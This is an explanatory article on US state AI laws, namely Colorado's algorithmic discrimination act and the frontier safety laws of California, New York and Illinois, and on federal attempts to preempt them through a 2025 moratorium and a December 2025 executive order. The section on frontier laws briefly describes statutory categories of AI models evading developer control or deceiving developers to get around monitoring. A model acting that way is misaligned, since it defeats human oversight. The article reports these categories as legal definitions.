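# Frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws as targets of federal preemption in the United States

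## Two kinds of state AI law and how federal law can override them

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so most rules written specifically for AI companies come from the states. Since 2025, the White House, members of Congress and technology companies have tried to override those rules through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution.

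Algorithmic discrimination laws require the makers or users of AI systems to guard against biased decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Colorado passed the best-known example in 2024. Frontier safety laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and, in one state, undergo audits. California, New York and Illinois have such laws. The two kinds of law address such different harms that a legislator could easily favour one and oppose the other, yet a single broadly worded federal clause would displace both.

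### Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on May 17, 2024. The act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a person, such as whether to hire, insure or house them. An AI output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so even a score that a recruiter reads before choosing whom to interview would have counted.

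The session law, the Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that comes from using an AI system and disfavours people on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability. The word "impact" brings in disparate impact, in which a neutral rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them. A lender whose scoring model was not given applicants' race could still have come within the definition if the model rejected Black applicants at unlawfully higher rates.

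Developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them to make or inform decisions about people, both owed consumers reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Reasonable care is an open-ended standard, familiar from negligence law. The act gave it content through a rebuttable presumption: a company that carried out certain steps counted as having used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists those steps. A developer had to

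- give deployers the documentation they needed to assess a system's impact;
- publish a statement of its high-risk systems and of how it managed their risks;
- tell the attorney general and known deployers about risks of discrimination within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused it or probably had.

Deployers had more duties, including a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review of each system for discrimination. According to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, impact assessments were due once a year and again within 90 days of a modification. Deployers also had to notify people when a high-risk system played a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong personal data, and offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Any business whose AI system was meant to interact with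 consumers had to tell them it was an AI system, whether or not the system was high-risk.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which sets civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company had a defence if it followed a recognised risk management framework and took specified measures to find and correct its violations. Banks and insurers counted as compliant if they were already subject to comparable rules for their sector.

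These duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 lawmakers moved the start to June 30, 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), a post by an AI auditing company. Colorado has since replaced the act with a different statute.

### The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the act as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act follows advice that Newsom had commissioned a year earlier. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust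 but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports provide a check on those disclosures.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on December 19, 2025. The governor signed it because of a deal to amend it, and the amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Illinois became the third state on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it goes beyond the other two laws by requiring independent audits.

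California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording. Each applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must do considerably more, and only they face the statutes' main civil penalties.

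All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased decisions about loans or jobs.

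A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes, among other things, which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies, how it protects a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. None of the statutes sets a maximum level of risk for a model. The state can fine a large developer for departing from its own framework, misdescribing it, or failing to file a required document or report.

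The reporting requirement is designed to cover only rare incidents. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

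Earlier versions of New York's act were stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test for large developers. The final version also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California protects whistleblowers but does not require audits; developers need only describe in their frameworks how they use third parties.

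Starting in 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the statute's transparency section, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe.

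New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file that names its owners and contact persons, and pays a share of the cost of oversight. The codified text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), as revised on April 3, 2026, keeps this rule. The requirement resembles a licence in form, but neither statute lets the agency refuse a statement because it considers a model too dangerous.

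| | Colorado SB 24-205, as enacted | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems; no computing or revenue test | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Harm | Algorithmic discrimination | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
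| Main duties | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notices, appeals | Framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency and incident reports, disclosure statement | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and annual audit |
| Deadline for reports to the state | 90 days after discovering discrimination | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
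| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; financial services department for disclosure statements | Attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
| Maximum main penalty | $20,000 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Start date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026; since replaced | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |

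### How common each kind is

Frontier safety laws and algorithmic discrimination laws are both rare among state AI laws. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 136 AI-related laws enacted in 2025, up from 99 the year before (*An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*, November 2025). Of these, 110, or 81 per cent, put no mandate on private developers or deployers. (MultiState's text mistakenly gives 69 per cent.) Most of the 110 dealt with government use of AI or with deepfakes, or contained no mandate at all. Among the 26 laws that bound private companies, SB 53 was the prominent broad one. Sixteen of the 26 placed duties on deployers, mostly on narrow subjects such as health care, chatbots and algorithmic pricing.

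By that count, one of the 136 laws was a frontier safety law. New York signed the RAISE Act a month later, and Illinois enacted a third frontier safety law in July 2026. The 2025 figures exclude Colorado's act, which dates from 2024. *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported in August 2025 that no state had enacted any of the bills modelled on Colorado's act, and that Virginia's governor had vetoed the one that came closest. A looser definition would include more laws. Bommasani and colleagues point out that numerous states, starting with California in 2018, have imposed consent or governance requirements on automated systems that make legally significant decisions.

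Most state AI laws are deepfake, chatbot and public-sector rules, so a federal clause that preempted every state AI law would mostly override those, regardless of which statutes its supporters object to.

### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can override state law expressly or by implication. In express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. In conflict preemption, which is implied, a court sets aside a state law because a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that state law could not require makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warning labels, because federal law required them to copy the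 brand-name label. As long as Congress has no comprehensive AI statute, state AI laws have little federal law to conflict with, so a broad override would in practice need an express clause.

How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Floor preemption displaces weaker state laws but lets more protective ones stand, as with the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed. Ceiling preemption also displaces stricter state laws on the same matter. For example, the Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding their own slaughterhouse requirements to the federal ones. If Congress required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as California does, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling.

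A moratorium bans states from passing or enforcing laws on a subject for a fixed number of years, and it does not have to replace those laws with a federal rule. Congress imposed one in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped new state taxes on internet access for three years. Later Congresses extended it and then made it permanent.

Most preemption statutes also include a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, for example, preempts state laws that relate to employee benefit plans but saves those that regulate insurance, banking or securities. The wording of a savings clause in a federal AI statute could treat the two kinds of state AI law differently. A clause that saved only laws of general application would preserve a state's ordinary civil rights statute, but not the frontier laws or an AI-specific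 act like Colorado's. If the clause instead saved state laws on catastrophic risk, the three frontier laws would stay in force and Colorado's act would be exposed to preemption.

The frontier statutes already make some room for federal rules. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true even without that provision. Provisions that let federal rules substitute for state ones are more useful in practice. California and New York may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is equivalent or stricter, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois lets a federal regime substitute for its whole act, but only if the regime includes comparable independent audits. A federal frontier law could therefore replace some state requirements with the states' consent, without preempting them.

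### What an executive order can and cannot do

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and the "Laws of the United States" precedence over state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It has the force of law only when the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes it. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not by itself make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules to comply with an international judgment. No statute gives the president a general power to cancel state AI laws.

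Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority that Congress has delegated to them. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which an appeals court overturned the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting municipal broadband networks.

An order can still put pressure on states. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue them, direct agencies to propose rules, and have officials attach conditions to grants where Congress has left them that discretion. A lawsuit may succeed without preemption if the state law directly violates the Constitution, for example by compelling speech, as companies argue disclosure rules do. In each case, the state law remains in force until a court blocks it or the legislature changes it.

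### Four questions for each case

Speeches, legal texts and results often diverge in disputes of this sort. A sponsor can hold up Colorado's act as the reason for a bill that would also cancel deepfake laws, and a federal order can condemn a statute that nobody then takes to court. Four questions keep these things apart:

1. **Which laws did the proponents name?** This covers speeches, fact sheets and preambles as well as lists of offending statutes.
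2. **Which laws did the legal text cover?** The answer depends on definitions, on whether the text sets a floor or a ceiling, and on any savings clause.
3. **Which laws did anyone act against?** Action means a lawsuit, a blocked bill, a withheld grant or direct pressure on legislators.
4. **What changed as a result?** A state may amend, delay or repeal a law for reasons of its own.

The delay to Colorado's act is a reason to be careful with the fourth. BABL AI attributes the delay to business complaints about complexity and readiness. Governor Polis signed the delay in August 2025, more than three months before the president issued his order against state AI laws.

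## The 2025 moratorium and defence bill proposals

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's tax and spending package. Colorado had enacted an algorithmic discrimination law, SB 24-205, but it had not yet taken effect. No state had a frontier safety law. Governor Newsom had vetoed California's first attempt at one, SB 1047, in September 2024, and SB 53 was still before the California legislature. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium. Supporters of the moratorium could therefore cite an enacted discrimination law, but only bills on frontier safety.

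### The House text

The House passed the package on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201, in the version published by the U.S. Congress, provided that for ten years no state or local government "may enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" three kinds of technology "entered into interstate commerce". It defined them broadly:

- An **AI model** was "a software component of an information system that implements artificial intelligence technology" and that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs.
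- An **AI system** was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that operates even partly using AI.
- An **automated decision system** was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues an output such as a score or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

The definition of an automated decision system closely matches the "substantial factor" test in SB 24-205. A model that gives loan applicants scores that can change the lender's decision would have met both. Colorado could not have enforced its duty of reasonable care or its requirements for impact assessments and notices to applicants.

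The definition of an AI model covered the large language models that frontier safety bills regulate, since these are software that turns inputs into outputs. A duty to publish a risk framework or report incidents regulates what a developer must do with its model. California might have argued that SB 53's whistleblower protections regulate how a company treats its employees and not the model itself, but it could not have argued this for the framework or reporting requirements.

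The exemptions did not protect either kind of law. To qualify for the main one, a law had to have the primary purpose and effect of removing obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures such as permits. It could not impose any substantive "design, performance, data-handling, documentation" or liability requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. Colorado's act and the frontier bills failed the first two conditions because they restrict AI and require documentation. The text joined the conditions with "and", so even a general civil rights statute was in doubt. If a court treated applying such a statute to a hiring algorithm as regulating the algorithm, the statute would have failed the first condition, because its primary purpose was not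 to remove obstacles to AI.

A separate exemption covered provisions that carry criminal penalties. House Republicans added it shortly before the vote, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. SB 24-205 and the frontier bills relied on civil penalties, so this exemption did not cover them either.

The proposed moratorium would have barred states from enforcing these laws, but not from passing them. California and New York could still have passed their frontier laws in 2025, but they could not have fined a developer under them until 2035. The proposal included no federal rules on discrimination or catastrophic risk to replace the state laws.

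### The Senate ties the moratorium to broadband money

Republicans were moving the package through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority without a filibuster. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not affect the budget or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose. Overriding a successful objection takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats.

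The House had anticipated the problem by placing the moratorium in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, found a closer link to the budget in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives states federal grants to build internet networks.

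Cruz's committee published two versions in June, and he negotiated a third with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. None of the four texts exempted Colorado's act or any frontier safety law.

| Text | Length | Pressure on states | Main exemptions, besides laws that ease the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Provisions with criminal penalties |
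| Senate, June 5 | 10 years | Ban on enforcement, backed by loss of BEAD funds | Requirements under generally applicable laws, such as common law |
| Senate, June 25 | 10 years | "Temporary pause" as a condition of funding | Generally applicable, technology-neutral laws |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | "Temporary pause" as a condition of funding | Generally applicable laws, with child safety and publicity rights as examples, if they do not burden AI unduly |

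The June 5 text, reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the House's definitions almost word for word and dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. It added $500 million to BEAD and barred the programme from committing money to a state that did not comply. It still banned enforcement outright, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thought made it unlikely to survive the Byrd Rule. The next version renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and tied it more tightly to the funding. Axios (2025) reported on June 23 that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, had approved a text with the new name.

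Senators disagreed about how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Cruz described an optional $500 million programme in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. On that reading, Colorado could have kept enforcing SB 24-205 by giving up its share of the $500 million. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition applied to all $42.45 billion in the BEAD programme. She pointed out that the text blocked spending under the entire BEAD statute and let federal officials take back money already committed to a state and reissue it with the new condition. On her reading, Utah, which had passed its own AI disclosure laws, would have risked $317 million.

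Cantwell was campaigning against the provision, but two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI also saw a problem with its effect on existing BEAD funding. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) listed this effect as a flaw that the drafters should fix. Any state with either kind of law would have found a condition on its full broadband grant far harder to refuse.

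### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the 99–1 vote

Blackburn announced her agreement with Cruz on June 29. It halved the moratorium to five years and listed examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. The voice exemption was meant for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians from AI imitations.

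To qualify for the exemption, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that this condition probably applied to every law on the list, and that the ELVIS Act would probably fail it because the act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. They also expected that companies could sue states directly to stop enforcement.

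Colorado's act and the frontier bills would have fared worse on that reading, because they apply only to AI and the list included neither algorithmic discrimination nor frontier safety. Colorado's best argument would have been that the compromise protected laws on deceptive practices, and that a violation of SB 24-205 counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's general consumer protection law. A court would have had good reason to reject that argument, because the underlying duties applied only to AI systems and the companies that make or use them.

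Supporters and critics disagreed about how the compromise would affect protections against discrimination. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* counted civil rights law among the generally applicable laws that would survive. The American Civil Liberties Union, in a warning circulated by Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, predicted that the moratorium would undermine state protections against discriminatory uses of AI in housing, credit and employment. Both could be right, because a rejected job applicant could still have sued an employer under an ordinary civil rights statute, but Colorado would have lost the assessments and notices that would have helped the applicant discover the discrimination. The exemption for common law would have had a similar effect for catastrophic risk. People injured in a disaster might have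 sued a developer for negligence, but no state could have required the developer to publish its safety plan beforehand.

The compromise lasted about a day before Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strip the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz also voted to remove the provision once the deal had failed, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reported. The lone vote against removal came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider bill. Trump signed the package without the moratorium, and no state law changed because of it.

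### Why Republicans objected

Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress first to pass preemptive federal laws on children's online safety and privacy. Until then, she argued, the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, backed her and praised states as a check on powerful corporations (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*).

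Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium that praised Utah's AI law and Arkansas's laws on deepfakes and digital replicas, MultiState reported. The moratorium's text was broad enough to give them reason to worry about their own states' laws. Cantwell's list of affected laws included profiling or risk-assessment provisions in the privacy statutes of 17 states, among them Texas, Tennessee and Indiana. It also included decades-old robocall laws in Louisiana and Arkansas, because automatic dialling systems arguably met the definition of AI.

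Blackburn did not defend rules on algorithmic discrimination or catastrophic risk in her statement, nor did the governors in their examples. A later bill could therefore meet most of these Republican objections by exempting laws on children, artists and deepfakes, while still preempting SB 24-205 and the frontier laws. Objections based on states' rights would be harder to satisfy this way.

Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who had signed SB 24-205, generally supported the moratorium because he wanted Congress to have time to write a national solution.

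### Which laws the two sides named

Supporters of the moratorium mostly talked about the number of state laws. In the House committee, Obernolte, chairman Brett Guthrie and Representative Laurel Lee all argued that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state rules. Lee thought small companies would suffer most. DLA Piper's summary of the debate does not record any of them naming a state statute, though it may have left out a passing reference. The National Association of Manufacturers also used the patchwork argument, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a technology industry group, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that state-by-state rules would slow the United States in its race with China.

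Cruz was more specific about the kind of law he disliked. Before the vote, in remarks published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, he said that any Republican who voted to strip the provision was siding with the "DEI speech police" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). When he withdrew the compromise, he blamed, among others, groups that wanted "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". Both complaints are about rules against bias, not about bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the harms that frontier bills address.

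Opponents also paid little attention to frontier safety. Cantwell's long list of threatened laws described SB 24-205 in detail and included chatbot bills still pending in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina, but omitted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed. The list in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) began with algorithmic bias in jobs and housing and had no entry for catastrophic risk.

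SB 53 drew more attention from the White House after California's legislature passed it that September. David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, criticised both SB 53 and Colorado's act on the *All-In* podcast, but for different reasons. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, he said that SB 53 was not bad by itself, but that if all 50 states set their own reporting rules and deadlines, start-ups would have to track them all.

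Sacks objected to the substance of Colorado's act, claiming that developers could comply only by building "a new DEI layer" into their models to prevent outputs with a disparate impact. He predicted that without a federal standard, "blue states" would drive the ban on algorithmic discrimination and models would end up promoting DEI.

This exaggerates what SB 24-205 required. Its duty of care covered high-risk decision systems, not everything a chatbot writes, and developers could gain the presumption of reasonable care through disclosure alone. Sacks's prediction had some basis, since some developers might still have adjusted their models to reduce their legal exposure, but the act did not require them to do so.

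A later deal could answer his complaint about SB 53 with a single federal reporting rule for frontier developers. Replacing Colorado's law with a federal one would not answer his other complaint, because he would presumably dislike a federal ban on algorithmic discrimination as much as a state one.

### The defence bill attempt

Federal money remained a means of putting pressure on states after the moratorium failed. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds. Cooper and colleagues noted in August that the plan set no criteria for which state laws counted as burdensome. They also doubted that a separate moratorium bill could pass, given the opposition in both parties.

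In November 2025, House Republican leaders instead planned to add preemption to another bill that Congress had to pass, the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Trump had left it to Cruz to report his support for the summer moratorium, but this time he endorsed preemption himself. Duball reported in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that on November 18 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes and promised that it would protect children and prevent censorship. The promise about children addressed one of Blackburn's main objections.

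Sacks had already argued that the moratorium failed because Republicans did not want to look like supporters of Big Tech, which he accused of censoring them during the pandemic. He said more Republicans would support preemption once they saw what Democratic states were doing with AI rules.

House leaders had not released any preemption text when MultiState analysed the plan in November, so there was no definition or savings clause to compare with the summer versions. MultiState expected a clause narrower than the moratorium that would win over some Republican states and "zero in on blue state laws" like SB 53. Narrowing a preemption clause therefore need not spare frontier laws, because the clause could exempt child safety and deepfake laws, which Republican states had also passed, and concentrate on frontier rules from California and New York.

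The plan drew the same objections as in the summer. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah criticised it. DeSantis called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech" and said that putting it in a defence bill was an "insult to voters". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri suggested that industry lobbying had revived the idea. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, argued that states had to take the lead because Congress had failed to produce suitable legislation.

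In early December, House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill, and Congress passed the bill without it. By then the White House had drafted an executive order against state AI laws. The order did not need a vote in Congress.

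## The December 2025 executive order, draft and signed text

On November 19, 2025, while House leaders were still trying to add preemption to the defence bill, the White House sent round a draft of an executive order against state AI laws. The draft ran to six pages and had the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Trump signed a revised version on December 11, after the defence bill attempt had failed, as Executive Order 14365, with the milder title "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

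The draft and signed versions of the order both directed federal officials to sue states, list objectionable state laws, attach conditions to grants and look for preemptive powers in existing statutes. Neither version could itself cancel a state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found the two virtually identical in substance. The largest change was in the opening section, which attacked both California's SB 53 and Colorado's act in the draft but mentions only Colorado's in the signed version.

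### The deleted passage on SB 53

The draft reached the press within a day. It was labeled "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft" (Macias, 2025, *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows*). Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that the text could still change. A White House spokesperson called talk of possible orders "speculation" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). *Rumored Trump EO*, a forum post, reproduces the whole draft from a machine transcription, and its main passages match those that Hendrix and Bullock quote.

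The draft order described SB 53, without giving its number, as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that California had recently enacted. It claimed that the law rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". It also said that Colorado's act might compel models to "embed DEI in their programming" and give false answers so that no protected group fared worse.

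They blamed both laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture usually means companies bend regulation to their advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The charge fits SB 53 better than Colorado's act, which deals with bias in hiring and lending and is not based on fears of a disaster.

Trump's signed order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains three complaints about state regulation:

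- Fifty different regimes make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups.
- Some state laws require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". Colorado's act is the example, because it "may even force AI models to produce false results".
- Some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce.

The signed order names a specific law only in its complaint about bias. The other two complaints could apply to any state's rules for AI developers, including the frontier safety laws. The signed order omits the draft's references to SB 53, catastrophic risk and regulatory capture.

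DLA Piper (2025) and Bullock both noted the deletion, but neither reported a reason for it, so any explanation is conjecture. Bullock pointed out that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had treated severe AI risks as a serious possibility, which the draft's dismissive language would have contradicted. The deletion also fits David Sacks's earlier remark that SB 53 was not bad by itself. It is equally possible that the White House wanted a shorter, less combative text.

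A smaller edit also helped SB 53. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have listed state laws that conflicted with the policy in section 1, which criticized SB 53. The signed order refers instead to section 2, a single sentence calling for American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Commerce could still decide that SB 53 conflicts with that sentence, but the order no longer implies that it does. Bullock thought the deletion had changed the targeting of SB 53 and similar laws from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

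### What Sacks said after the signing

Sacks discussed the order on Bloomberg Tech on December 12, the day after Trump signed it. He said the provision on lawsuits was meant for the most burdensome state rules and called Colorado's act "probably the most excessive" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York.

Sacks expressed uncertainty but did not promise to leave the frontier laws alone. The report does not record which California or New York laws he had in mind, and both states regulate AI in several other ways. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law, until a week after the interview. Sacks also complained about compliance costs, as he had with SB 53, describing fifty states "running in fifty different directions".

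State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, saw the order as a threat to the law. He said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, California would "see them in court". Insurance Journal described the order as the result of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Law firms also expected the order to reach beyond Colorado. Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* concluded that the order mainly targeted comprehensive laws like Colorado's and rules for developers of large language models and other general-purpose systems. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) predicted that the Commerce list would include laws on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency.

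### The operative sections

The order does not define a "State AI law", so its reach depends on what each section tells an agency to look for.

| Section | Instruction | Algorithmic discrimination laws | Frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | Within reach | Within reach |
| 4 | Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" laws | Within reach through both "truthful outputs" and compelled disclosure | Within reach through compelled disclosure |
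| 5 | Agencies withhold broadband money and consider conditions on other grants | Within reach | Within reach |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Partly within reach | The closest match |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal law preempts rules that alter "truthful outputs" | The intended target | Largely outside |
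| 8 | White House advisers recommend preemptive legislation | Not exempt | Not exempt |

### Lawsuits under section 3

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for any other reason the attorney general identifies. It can use these grounds against laws on both catastrophic risk and discrimination.

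The task force still has to persuade a court, using arguments that were available before Trump signed the order. Bullock expected the Commerce Clause argument to fail against the frontier laws. He also saw little promise in arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, since few of those regulations deal with AI. A company that faced high costs under a plausibly preempted state law could have sued on its own, and he knew of no company that had brought such a case against the best-known state AI laws. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union called the plan a collection of "faulty legal theories" in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026).

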